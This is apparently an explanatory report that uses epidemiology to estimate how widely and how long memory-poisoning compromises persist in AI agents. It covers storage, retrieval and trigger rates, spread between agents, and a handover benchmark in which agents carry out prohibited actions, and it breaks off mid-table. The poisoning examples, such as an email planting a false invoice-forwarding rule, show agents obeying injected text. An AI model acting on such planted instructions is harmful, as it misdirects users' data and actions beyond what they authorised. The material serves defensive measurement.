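# Estimating how widely and how long hidden compromises persist among AI agents with memory

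## What is a latent compromise, and how is it measured?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a browser or a command line, which it uses to carry out tasks for a user. Early agents started each task with no memory of earlier ones. Many now keep notes between sessions, and a false note can remain stored for weeks before it causes the agent to do anything wrong. A latent compromise is corrupted stored state that can change an agent's behaviour later but is not changing it now. An agent whose stored state is corrupted is called a carrier, whether or not it has misbehaved yet.

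Agents carrying a latent compromise are hard to count because most of them look normal at the time of the count, just as most people with a slow infection look healthy. Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades, and much of their method applies to agents if we define the terms exactly.

### What a stateful agent stores

A stateful agent stores information and reads it back in later sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, classifies agents by whether their information persists, not by how long they run. An agent that wakes once a day and consults its notes is stateful, but one that runs continuously and resets after every request is not. The stored information includes lists of open tasks, permissions, login credentials and rules about when to act unprompted, as well as facts about the user and summaries of past work.

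Ordinary consumer products work this way. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that can shape a reply. At first the product saved single items during a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process now builds the memory out of many conversations, for hundreds of millions of users and over several years. Coding agents keep much of their state in plain files. *Bad Memory* (2026) studies these files in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and describes them as workspace files that the user can open and read.

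OpenClaw, a framework for running personal agents, loads certain files in every session, including one with operating instructions and one that sets persona and tone. A corrupted line in one of these files is therefore present in every conversation, whereas a corrupted memory entry usually has to match the topic before the agent retrieves it.

### How corrupted text gets in

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can mistake the material for instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, someone puts an instruction into an email, web page or document that an agent may later read. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save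 the statement as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email is no longer in its context.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) splits the process into three steps. The system writes the false memory, a later session retrieves it, and the model uses it. In the paper's notation, a session with input U turns the memory M into M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), where W decides what to save. A later session with input U′ produces the reply G(U′, R(U′, M′)), where R picks the memories to show and G is the model that answers. The original document does not appear in the second expression, so the effect outlasts the session and can show up when the attacker is absent.

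Each step can fail, and systems differ widely in how often they complete the first, storing the false memory. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stored it in up to 99.8% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 15 of the 200 trials aimed at agents' actions. Some memory systems save their notes after the conversation, so a compromise's duration should be measured from when the false memory is saved, not from when the agent reads the content that caused it.

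Corruption can occur without an attacker. Ding and colleagues cite work in which routine interactions gradually weaken an agent's habit of asking for confirmation, until its stored state permits more than the user ever agreed to. Such cases are much harder to count because they have no clear start.

### Where corrupted state can sit

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) sorts the possible locations of corruption by how long it lasts in each and what it takes to clear it. These locations include retrieval stores, which are collections of documents that the agent searches for relevant material, and skills, which are installable packages of instructions, often with code.

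| Location | How long corruption lasts | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or an adapter added to them | As long as anyone runs that copy | Replacing it with a known good copy |
| Memory, retrieval store, saved experience | As long as the store or a synchronised copy exists | Rebuilding the store from records of known origin |
| Startup prompt, identity file, configuration | Across restarts | Restoring a signed version kept out of the agent's reach |
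| Skills, plugins and hooks | Across restarts; a common update can reach many agents | Uninstalling, rebuilding the runtime, replacing exposed credentials |
| Templates and other metadata packaged with a model | As long as the package stays installed | Reinstalling the whole package |
| A document or message in the current session | Normally until the session ends | Clearing the context and quarantining the document |

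The last row matters because its contents can be copied into the others. Matsuoka treats an injected instruction as transient until something copies it into a lasting store, and calls an implant durable if it survives clearing the current context. Corruption can also spread from one row to another. *Bad Memory* cites a security firm's report of malicious skills that altered agents' memory and identity files. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compares session context, memory and skills under the same attack strategies, on the premise that where an attack is planted affects what happens later.

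Compromised model weights are outside the scope here because a backdoor trained into a model before release reaches every user of that model at installation, which leaves no gradual build-up to estimate. State acquired after release accumulates agent by agent, at different times, and epidemiologists built their methods for that situation. A poisoned skill that thousands of agents install on the same day falls between these two cases, and resembles an outbreak from one contaminated well more than a contagion.

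### One agent's timeline

Suppose that the invoice agent reads the false email and stores the preference on day 0. The dates that follow are invented.

| Day | Event | Interval since day 0 | Counterpart in disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corruption: the agent stores the false preference | | Infection |
| 12 | First onward transmission: the agent copies the preference into a handover note, and a colleague's agent stores it | Delay to transmission, 12 days | Latent period (approximately) |
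| 30 | First activation: the agent sends an invoice to the false address | Silent period, 30 days | Incubation period |
| 45 | Detection: an accountant notices | Dwell time, 45 days | Time to diagnosis |
| 60 | Removal: the last copy in the agent's stored state disappears | Time to removal, 60 days | Duration of infection |

An activation is a session in which the agent retrieves the corrupted state and acts on it. Copying the text into an outgoing file counts here as transmission, and counts as an activation only if the agent also follows the instructions in the text. This convention is a little artificial, but it separates activation, which is equivalent to symptoms, from transmission, which is equivalent to infectiousness.

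*Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms* (Milwid, Steriu and colleagues, 2016) defines the incubation period as the time from infection to symptoms, and the latent period as the time from infection until the person can infect others. The word "latent" can therefore mislead readers who know its meaning in epidemiology, because an agent with a latent compromise may already be transmitting it, whereas a person in the latent period cannot yet transmit the disease.

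The order of the two events affects how well isolation works. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, a modelling study of COVID-19 and similar diseases, contrasts SARS-CoV-2, which people often pass on before they feel ill, with the original SARS virus, which typically causes symptoms well before people become infectious. Isolating the visibly ill works far better against the original SARS virus. The invoice agent resembles SARS-CoV-2, so anyone who waits for a misdirected invoice before isolating it is 18 days late. With other dates, the order could be reversed.

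Because nobody observes exactly when infectiousness begins, researchers commonly use the first day a test detects the virus instead, as *Latent and incubation periods of Delta, BA.1, and BA.2 variant cases* explains. For an agent, the first contaminated file it writes is a similar substitute. Like the first positive test, it tends to come after infectiousness begins, because the agent may have been able to transmit for days before anyone asked it to write something.

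Some models of agent outbreaks do not separate the two events. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) move a session from "exposed" to "infected" when it either emits or carries out a harmful continuation. This definition suits their study of how unsafe behaviour spreads, but the silent period and the latent period cannot be estimated separately from it. The two periods can be very different. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which a filter blocked the harmful command but left the corruption in place and able to spread, producing an "asymptomatic carrier", so that agent's silent period might never end.

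Detection and removal can also occur separately. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and that its "Don't mention this again" control leaves the underlying source in place. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that memory entries remain when the conversation behind them expires or the user deletes it. A user who finds and deletes the poisoned conversation can thus still own a carrier. A routine rewrite of the memory may also drop the false entry before anyone notices it, in which case the compromise has a time to removal but no dwell time.

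A clean agent can also become a carrier again if shared files, message boards or other stores corrupt it. Stores that can do this form a reservoir. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-propagating attacks, models repeat corruption by giving each carrier a fixed chance per cycle of having the corruption removed, after which the agent is susceptible again. At the 5% chance the study uses for sporadic monitoring, removal takes 20 cycles on average.

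In practice, the date of a compromise is known only approximately. If a lab saves a copy of each memory store once a month and finds a false entry in the June copy but not in the May one, it knows only that the corruption happened between the two copies, which statisticians call interval censoring. More detailed logs would narrow the gap, but they are not always available. For example, Anthropic notes that its audit log for organisations does not record individual members' memory edits.

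### A fleet of one million agents

The calculations from here on use the same invented fleet of one million agents. Each agent has ten conversations a day, the number of carriers grows by 10% a day, and the mean silent period is 30 days.

The fleet produces ten million conversations a day. The number of carriers doubles about every 7.3 days and grows 17.4-fold in 30 days, so by the time a typical new carrier first misbehaves, there are about 17 times as many carriers as when it was corrupted. At this rate, 1,000 carriers would grow to fill the whole fleet in about 72 days, but growth must slow before then as clean agents run out.

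Thirty days at ten conversations a day is 300 conversations. If the chance of activation is the same in each, it is about one in 300.

### Which unit to count

On the day the fleet has 1,000 carriers, one agent in 1,000 is a carrier. The carriers hold 10,000 conversations that day, so one conversation in 1,000 involves a carrier. But the compromise activates in only about 33 of those conversations, or about one in 300,000 across the fleet. A lab that reported the share of bad conversations as the share of compromised agents would underestimate the number of compromised agents by a factor of about 300.

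Published studies differ in the same way. Yang and colleagues report both the share of runs in which the attacker succeeds at least once after the poisoning and the share of later tasks in which the attacker succeeds. For a run with 20 later tasks and one success, the first measure gives 100% and the second 5%. Wu and colleagues count pairs of agent and session, because the same model can be clean in one session and compromised in another at once. This works when the corruption is in the conversation, but if it is in a memory that ten sessions share, the method can count one corrupted store as ten cases.

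Stores also don't correspond one-to-one with agents. Anthropic gives each Claude project its own memory, while ordinary chat and the cloud version of its Cowork product share a memory. A user may therefore have several stores, including one that serves two products.

The number of carriers also depends on whether the term means files or agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) uses "persistent carrier" for a stored file or object, whereas "carrier" in this report always means an agent. If 200 agents read and absorb one corrupted file, that is one carrier by the paper's definition and 200 by this report's. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studies assistants with private memories whose users exchange files, counts agents and files separately. An assistant in that study can store the attacker's goal but drop the instruction that would pass it on, so measuring the share of infected agents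 requires first deciding whether such an assistant counts as infected.

The count also depends on what makes an entry corrupt. Yang and colleagues sort memory entries into exact copies, rewritten versions that keep the meaning, and fragments that keep part of it. Whether a fragment makes an agent a carrier is a judgement that a lab should make before it starts counting. The simplest general rule is to count each agent once and call it a carrier if anything it can read back in a later session is corrupt.

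### Prevalence, incidence and time to removal

Prevalence is the share of agents that are carriers at a given moment. Incidence is the number of new carriers per unit of time. When the two are stable, a simple identity connects them:

prevalence = incidence × mean time to removal

Ignoring growth for now, suppose that 100 agents in the fleet become carriers each day and each stays one for 60 days on average. The fleet then has 100 × 60 = 6,000 carriers, a prevalence of 0.6%. *Type 1 diabetes in 2017* uses the same rule to estimate how many people live with diabetes, and states that the rule requires new cases to balance departures.

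The rule overstates prevalence when many agents are carriers, because an agent that is already a carrier cannot become a new one. *Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies* gives the exact form as P = IT / (IT + 1), where I is the daily rate of corruption per clean agent and T is the mean time to removal. With I at 1% a day and T at 60 days, the simple product IT is 60%, but the exact prevalence is 37.5%. With I at 0.01% a day and the same T, the two are nearly equal, at 0.600% and 0.596%. Epidemiologists often regard a condition as rare when its prevalence is below 10%, the threshold used in *Reporting of structural population assumptions in prevalence-based studies of animal feeding operations*.

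The identity can also be rearranged to estimate duration. Cancer researchers estimate how long tumours stay silent but detectable by dividing the prevalence of tumours that screening finds before symptoms by the incidence of cancer. *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening* found eight studies that did so. The simplest version assumes that the test misses nothing. For agents, a scan that found 3,000 silent carriers in a fleet with 100 first activations a day would imply a silent period of 30 days. If the scan's sensitivity, the share of carriers that it flags, were only 50%, it would find 1,500 and imply 15 days unless the lab corrected for the misses. False alarms inflate the count, so the scan's specificity, the share of clean agents that it passes, also affects the estimate.

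Multiplying the number of new carriers per day by how long each lasts gives the wrong total while a compromise is growing. If each carrier lasts exactly 60 days, today's total is the number added over the past 60 days. In the steady fleet, 100 were added every day, for a total of 6,000. If the daily number instead grows by 10% a day and reaches 100 today, it was 91 yesterday, 51 a week ago and less than one at the start of the period, for a total of about 1,100. The error is more dangerous when the total is used to estimate the daily number. A lab that found 6,000 carriers in the growing fleet and divided by 60 would conclude that 100 agents a day were being compromised, when today's true figure was about 550.

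According to Milwid and colleagues, early in an outbreak in a simple epidemic model, incidence divided by prevalence and multiplied by the mean duration equals the reproduction number R, the average number of agents that one carrier corrupts. The steady-state identity goes wrong in the growing fleet because using it amounts to assuming that R is 1. The calculation for that fleet gives about 5.5, if all the growth comes from agents corrupting one another.

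The estimate of the silent period can be off by even more. If every silent period lasts exactly 30 days, dividing silent carriers by daily first activations in the growing fleet gives about 180 days, because today's activations come from the much smaller group that became carriers a month ago. If each carrier has the same chance of activation every day, the division still gives 30 days. So the size of the error depends on how silent periods vary between agents, not just on their mean.

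Averaging the silent periods of closed cases makes a slow compromise look quick, because it leaves out the cases that are still silent. If the number of agents ever corrupted grows 10% a day, about half of them became carriers within the past week or so, and none of those can yet appear in the records with a silent period of 30 days. Statisticians call this loss of unfinished cases right truncation.

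## How long does a corrupted memory stay silent, and what reactivates it?

In the invoice example, the false memory stayed silent for 30 days. The length of the silent period depends on what happens after day 0, when the memory is written. Writing happens once, but the other two steps described earlier, retrieval and use, can succeed or fail in every later conversation. The memory also has to survive later updates, though its wording may change as long as its influence remains (*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, 2026).

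### Rates for each step

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step separately. They made 700 pairs, each combining an ordinary document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change how an assistant talks or advises, and in the other 200, what an agent does with its tools. The researchers counted how often each of six models stored the false memory. For the later steps, they placed 400 false memories among harmless ones, removed the original document and opened a new conversation, which touched on the memory's subject in half of the cases. A language model judged whether the result followed the false memory, and its judgments of agents' actions matched human judgments 97.5% of the time.

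In the table, each cell gives the percentage for advice first and for actions second. The last two columns cover related conversations only.

| Model | Stored the false memory | Acted on it when shown it | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 / 97.0 | 42 / 83 | 41.0 / 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 / 91.5 | 54 / 79 | 58.0 / 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 / 6.5 | 69 / 60 | 52.0 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 / 67.0 | 83 / 89 | 73.9 / 60.0 |
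| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 / 81.0 | 78 / 82 | 69.0 / 66.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 / 88.5 | 85 / 80 | no figure |

A stored memory must be retrieved before an agent can act on it. In the main tests, a separate model chose which memories to show. It chose the false one in 90–98% of related conversations, but in unrelated ones only 3–8% of the time for advice and 13–18% for actions.

The whole chain therefore succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of related cases for advice, but in only 0–1% of unrelated ones. The researchers tested the stages separately and combined the results, so the range does not come from following agents from a poisoned document to a misdeed. The last column is not the exact product of the others because it comes from a smaller set of cases and measures use only among memories the selecting model had picked.

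The 41.0–73.9% range includes failures to store the memory, but a carrier has already stored it. The range also applies only when the user raises the subject, and none of these experiments measures how often real users do. It therefore can't be used as a carrier's chance of activating in a given conversation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why storage should be considered separately from the later stages. It seldom stored memories aimed at actions, so a fleet running on it would gain few carriers from this attack. But when the researchers showed it such a memory, it acted on it in 60% of related tasks. The few carriers in that fleet might therefore not stay silent much longer than carriers running on other models.

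### Always shown, or only when relevant

How long a corrupted memory stays silent can depend more on how the product retrieves memories than on which model it uses. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), reactivation is guaranteed when the application always loads the memory, but probabilistic when it depends on a matching query.

An agent can have a false memory in view without acting on it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, agents with the false memory in view followed it in 78.8% of related tasks and 12.2% of unrelated ones. Even the lower rate is about one task in eight, so an agent doing ten unrelated tasks a day with the memory in view would typically act on it within a day.

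Similarity search converts texts into lists of numbers and returns the stored entries closest to the request. It returns a fixed number of entries, however poor the match. When it returned five, the false memory was among them in only 3–6% of unrelated conversations that asked for advice, but in 98–99% of those that asked for actions. The researchers attribute this to the search scoring requests to an agent as similar to false memories about an agent's work. The same corrupted entry could therefore stay silent for a month in a product that gives advice but only for an afternoon in one that takes actions.

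### Does the memory last that long?

Memory systems also change what they store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that a system may summarise entries, delete old ones in favour of new ones, or merge new details into existing ones, and that each of these changes affects whether a poisoned entry comes back. According to *MemPoison* (2026), several older attacks were much less effective against systems that extract and rewrite facts than against stores that keep text verbatim.

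Few experiments count the sessions between corruption and activation. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did so with Claude Code running on two models. Each test exposed the agent to a rule, ran zero, two or four unrelated business sessions, and then set the same task regardless of the gap. Among cases in which the agent had stored the rule, the share in which it followed the rule fell from 70% with no sessions in between to 60% after four on GPT-5, and from 62.5% to 50% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On each model, the agent stopped following the rule in nine cases when the gap grew from zero to four sessions, but started following it in three others.

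In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) put up to five harmless question-answering tasks between planting a malicious rule in an agent's memory and testing it. A rule about calendar events hardly weakened, going from 96.7% to 93.3% in Claude Code and from 90.0% to 86.7% in OpenClaw. A rule about emails fell from 36.7% to 10.0% in OpenClaw, and one about online forms fell from 86.7% to 50.0% in Claude Code. The percentages move in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests 30 trials per figure, so the calendar drops are too small to mean much.

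These gaps are short, and *Bad Memory* uses only one benign session. An agent that has ten conversations a day completes five sessions in half a day, whereas the silent period in the fleet example lasts 300 conversations.

A corrupted memory may also become active again without anyone noticing. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, agents that had kept an injected rule followed it, completed the user's task and showed no odd behaviour in 55.7% of cases, averaged over four set-ups.

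### Results from longer sequences

Yang and colleagues followed agents for longer with their benchmark MemoryDojo, which has 155 trajectories (sequences of tasks that share one memory). Ninety-three stay within one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack messages) and last 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the domains and last up to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed sequences after loading the memory with about 48 harmless past conversations. A false instruction appears in one tool result, usually in the first session, and can affect later sessions only through memory.

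The benchmark measures persistence, when a later session retrieves an entry from the poisoned session, and propagation, when it retrieves a copy made afterwards. Propagation here covers only copying within one agent's memory, not spread between agents. The benchmark has two success rates: behavioural reach is the share of runs with at least one later success for the attacker, and task-level reach is the share of later tasks on which the attacker succeeds.

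The table gives percentages for the single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6-Luna, before the researchers tuned the instruction to each memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Later tasks that retrieved the corruption | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Graphiti | Graph of people, things and relations | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
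| Letta | A core that it always shows, plus archives | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 |

Four of the systems stored some form of the instruction in nearly every run, and Mem0 did so in 61%. The systems differ mostly in what happens after storage. In one Graphiti run, the store held the exact text, but the search returned only extracted relations, which omitted the instruction. Such an agent is a carrier and may never activate.

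Depending on the system, 60–82% of retrievals contained only the original entry, 1–8% contained only copies, and the rest contained both. After tuning, task-level reach rose to between 9% (Graphiti) and 46% (Letta), and copies appeared more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that several corrupted entries can make a false rule look like an established requirement. If so, each activation that leaves a copy makes the next one more likely, and the first silent period would tend to be the longest.

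In the mixed trajectories, task-level reach was lower more than 30 sessions after the poisoning than in the first ten for every system except Letta, where it stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta includes its core memory in every session. But after the 48 harmless conversations, task-level reach dropped from 14.3% to zero for Letta, from 8.2% to 4.7% for A-MEM, and from 8.4% to 5.3% for Memora. A lab that measured silent periods only on new agents could therefore greatly underestimate them for agents with years of history.

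### A waiting-time model

Let q be the chance that a conversation raises the relevant subject, r the chance that the system then retrieves the false memory, and u the chance that the model then acts on it. The chance of activation in one conversation is

a = q × r × u

In the fleet example, the subject comes up in one conversation in 180, retrieval succeeds 75% of the time (r = 0.75), and the agent uses the retrieved memory 80% of the time (u = 0.80). This gives a = 1/180 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 1/300. At ten conversations a day, the rate is λ = 1/30 per day and the mean silent period is 30 days. The experiments make the values of r and u plausible, but the 1 in 180 is invented, and the result depends on it as strongly as on r and u.

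If every conversation carries the same chance, the share of carriers still silent after t days is approximately

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Half of the carriers have activated by day 21. On day 30, 37% are still silent, and on day 90, 5% are. Activation times vary widely around the average, even when all agents are identical.

This version assumes that the memory lasts until it activates. If it instead has a chance d in each conversation of losing its effect for good, because an update deletes or garbles it, the share of carriers that ever activate is about a/(a + d). With d also at 1 in 300, half of them activate, after 15 days on average. The fastest loss in the short experiments, the fall from 70% to 60% over four sessions, is a loss of about 3.8% per session. If that pace continued, only about 8% of carriers would ever activate, after two and a half days on average.

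Nobody should take that extrapolation literally, given how well the calendar rule held up, but it affects how a lab reads its records. A short average silent period could mean that corrupted memories activate quickly, or that most wear off first and the lab only sees those that activate quickly.

### Why some carriers stay silent far longer

Some corrupted memories stay silent much longer when agents differ in how often they are used. Suppose that half of the agents have 19 conversations a day and half have one, so that the average is still ten. Corrupted memories take 16 days on average to activate in the busy agents and 300 days in the quiet ones. After 90 days, 37% of all carriers are still silent, compared with 5% if every agent had ten conversations a day. Nearly all of the silent carriers are in the quiet half.

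Real rates would vary more smoothly. A common choice is the gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities with a parameter k that sets how much they vary. A carrier with rate λ is still silent at time t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over gamma-distributed rates gives

S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−k)

where k/b is the average rate. This is a Pareto-type distribution (statisticians also call it the Lomax distribution), and its tail shrinks much more slowly than an exponential one. The table keeps the average rate at one activation per 30 days and varies only k.

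| Days since corruption | Still silent, same rate for all | Still silent, k = 2 | Still silent, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 44% | 50% |
| 90 | 5% | 16% | 25% |
| 180 | 0.2% | 6% | 14% |
| 365 | under 0.001% | 2% | 8% |

With k = 2 the mean silent period is 60 days, although the average rate has not changed. With k = 1 the mean is infinite. The carriers most likely to activate do so early, so those still silent are increasingly the slow ones. For k = 2, the daily chance of activation among silent carriers starts at 1 in 30 and falls to 1 in 120 by day 180. A carrier that has been silent for 180 days will stay silent for another 240 on average. The fleet example omits this long tail because it uses one rate for every agent. Estimating k from real cases is also difficult, because the slowest cases are missing from the records.

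Some evidence suggests that carriers do differ this much. In the results from Yang and colleagues, Letta agents acted on the false instruction in 15.3% of later tasks. Given the trajectory lengths, about 65% of runs would have contained at least one activation if activations were independent across tasks. Only 16.7% did, so a small group of runs activated repeatedly while most never did. A-MEM shows weaker clustering, with at least one activation in 46% of runs, compared with about 75% expected under independence. Part of this clustering comes from the benchmark's design, which sets a different objective in each domain, but users would also differ from one another in subject matter.

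The 80% figure for use is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that every carrier acts on the memory four times out of five, or that four carriers in five always act on it and the fifth never does. In the second case, most carriers activate after 24 days on average and the rest stay silent permanently. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by testing the same corrupted agent repeatedly, but not by trying each memory only once.

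### Kinds of trigger

So far the trigger has been an ordinary subject of conversation. Matsuoka lists other conditions that could activate dormant behaviour, some demonstrated and some only plausible. Sorted by what they do to the waiting time, they look like this:

| Trigger | What sets the wait |
|---|---|
| A rare word or fixed phrase | Whether anyone ever uses it |
| Two or three subjects together | How often they coincide |
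| A date, or a sign that the agent is in real use | The calendar or the launch, however many conversations take place |
| An organisation, language or region | Whether the agent ever works in that setting |
| A particular tool or permission | When the owner connects or grants it |
| State that builds up over several turns | How long the user's conversations run |
| Text in an email, document or web page | When someone sends or publishes it |

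A corrupted memory stays silent much longer if it activates only when two subjects come up in the same conversation. If each subject comes up in one conversation in 180, independently of the other, both appear together in one conversation in 32,400. With the same rates of retrieval and use, activation takes 54,000 conversations on average, or almost 15 years at ten a day. Subjects usually aren't independent, though. If the second comes up in a tenth of the conversations that contain the first, the average wait is 300 days. In either case, a lab that watched for a month would see almost no activations.

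Some carriers also lack the means to act. Matsuoka describes a scenario in which some of the agents that read a triggering email can only draft text, while others can run commands or use cloud credentials. The agents that can only draft text can remain carriers without doing damage. Giving one of them a new permission months after the corruption could make it dangerous without any change to its memory.

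Date triggers distort the records differently because they activate all carriers on the same day. Each carrier's silent period is the time from its corruption to that day, which may be a week for one and a year for another. The average silent period therefore reflects when the corruptions happened and can't be used to predict how long the next compromise will stay silent.

### Relapsing malaria and latent tuberculosis

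A silent corrupted memory behaves somewhat like *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite that leaves dormant forms in the liver. These can cause new attacks weeks or months after the first. Drugs that clear only the parasites in the blood end the fever but leave the liver forms in place. Similarly, deleting a poisoned document doesn't remove a rule the agent has already saved from it, and proving that a clean-up reached the stored copy requires separate tests.

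An injected instruction can take effect at once, much as vivax malaria often begins with an attack soon after the mosquito bite. Huang and colleagues saw private data leak in the same session in 6.4–73.9% of trials, depending on the agent and model. Such a leak does not end the silent period as defined here, because the agent is still acting on the document rather than on stored state.

Without treatment, about 5–10% of people with latent tuberculosis ever fall ill, roughly half of them within two years of infection. The rest carry the bacteria without symptoms, many of them for life. The risk varies greatly from person to person, and HIV raises it many times over. Compromised agents would vary in a similar way if most rarely encountered the trigger and a few encountered it every day. The mean time to illness describes only the minority of infected people who fall ill, and the mean silent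 period of agents would likewise describe only those whose corrupted memory is reactivated.

Vivax malaria relapses on a rough schedule that depends on the strain. Tropical strains often relapse within weeks, and some temperate ones after eight months or more. A corrupted memory that depends on its user's requests to activate has no such schedule. If the user stops using the agent, the memory can stay silent indefinitely and then activate in the first week after the user returns.

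The tuberculosis comparison fails most seriously when a single trigger reaches every carrier at once. People with latent tuberculosis fall ill one by one, for reasons particular to each of them, but an email or a popular web page could activate many compromised agents on the same day. The 1,000 carriers in the fleet example normally produce about 33 activations a day. If a message that raises the relevant subject reached all of them on one day, 75% retrieved the corrupted memory, and 80% of those used it, about 600 would activate, with no warning in the lab's earlier activation counts.

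Matsuoka treats such a broadcast as an outside event, separate from any spread between agents, and notes that its sender need not be the one who planted the rule. Up to 5 August 2026, he found no publicly documented case of the full sequence from dormant rule to damage across a population.

A broadcast would also distort the estimate of the silent period. Suppose only a broadcast message can activate the rule, and the number of carriers has been growing by 10% a day. The average carrier is then about ten days old when the message arrives, so the recorded silent periods would average about ten days. That average would be the same if the sender had waited another month, because it depends only on the carriers' growth rate.

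## How does a compromise spread from one agent to another?

In the fleet example, the number of carriers grows by 10% a day. Some new carriers may come from a common source, such as a skill that many agents install. Others come from existing carriers, because agents write files, messages and handover notes that other agents read. The reproduction number R is the average number of new carriers that each existing carrier produces, so it excludes those from a common source. A compromise can keep growing after its original source has disappeared if R is above 1, but the spread dies out if R is below 1.

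### What makes up R

Matsuoka breaks the number of new carriers that one carrier produces into five factors. For a single kind of agent this gives

R = contact rate × active lifetime × delivery × adoption × persistence

The table uses invented values, chosen to reproduce the R of about 5.5 calculated earlier for the growing fleet. The controls come from Matsuoka.

| Factor | Meaning | Value | What lowers it |
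|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rate | How often another agent reads something the carrier wrote | 0.5 a day | Isolating agents' messages |
| Active lifetime | How long the carrier goes on spreading | 60 days | Faster detection, revoking credentials |
| Delivery | Chance that the corruption is in what the other agent reads | 0.35 | Quarantining suspect documents |
| Adoption | Chance that the reader accepts it | 0.75 | Stricter parsing of incoming text |
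| Persistence | Chance that it then enters lasting storage | 0.70 | Startup files that the agent cannot change |

The carrier has 30 contacts in 60 days, and about 18% of them produce a new carrier. Because the factors multiply, halving any one only lowers R to about 2.8, but halving three lowers it to 0.7. Finding carriers after 10 days instead of 60 would lower R to 0.9, assuming they spread the corruption at a steady pace. If they spread it mostly in the first week, faster detection helps much less.

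How fast a compromise spreads depends on both R and the generation interval, the time from an agent's own corruption to the corruptions it causes. If R is 2, the number of new carriers doubles every week when the generation interval is a week, and every two months when it is two months. To work out R from how fast its count is growing, a lab therefore also needs to estimate the generation interval.

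### Two groups that sustain each other

Agents in real fleets differ in how much they share. A next-generation matrix accounts for this with a separate R for each pair of groups. Matsuoka works through an example with two groups: networked agents that can write to shared stores, and more isolated agents that still read some of what the first group produces. All of his values are made up for illustration.

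| One carrier among the | New networked carriers | New isolated carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Networked agents | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated agents | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Neither group could sustain the compromise alone. Starting from 100 carriers, the networked group by itself would produce 75 new ones, then 56, then 42. With both groups connected, 100 networked carriers produce 75 networked and 40 isolated ones, 115 in total. The next two generations have about 126 and 138. The growth per generation settles at the matrix's largest eigenvalue, also called its spectral radius, which plays the role of R for the whole population:

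R = [0.75 + 0.45 + √((0.75 − 0.45)² + 4 × 0.40 × 0.55)] / 2 = 1.092

Following one networked carrier shows where the growth comes from. Through spread within its own group, it leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 networked carriers, counting itself. These corrupt 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, which become 2.9 through spread within the isolated group. The 2.9 in turn corrupt 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked agents. One networked carrier has thus produced 1.6 new ones by way of the other group. When each group's own R is below 1, the general test for growth is

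R(N→I) × R(I→N) > (1 − R(N→N)) × (1 − R(I→I))

where N is the networked group and I the isolated one. Here 0.22 exceeds 0.1375.

Matsuoka's controlled version isolates messages, quarantines imported files, locks startup state and removes carriers faster. The matrix entries fall to 0.35 and 0.08 in the first row and 0.10 and 0.12 in the second, and the spectral radius falls to 0.381. One networked carrier then leads to about 1.7 carriers in total, including itself, before the spread stops. A lab could also bring the spectral radius of the original matrix below 1 by reducing only the flow from isolated to networked agents, from 0.55 to below 0.34.

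The threshold holds only early on, while clean agents are plentiful, conditions stay about the same, and carriers act independently. Nobody has yet measured such a matrix in a real fleet. Matsuoka proposes doing this in a contained test, by measuring each factor separately for each pair of groups.

### Adoption after exposure

Adoption is the easiest of the five factors to test in a laboratory. Wu and colleagues, at Tencent, tested it with RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 administrative and technical scenarios. Each agent worked on a normal task, received a direct request to take a prohibited action, or took over a job from an agent that was about to take one. A protected log recorded whether the agent carried out the prohibited action.

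| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

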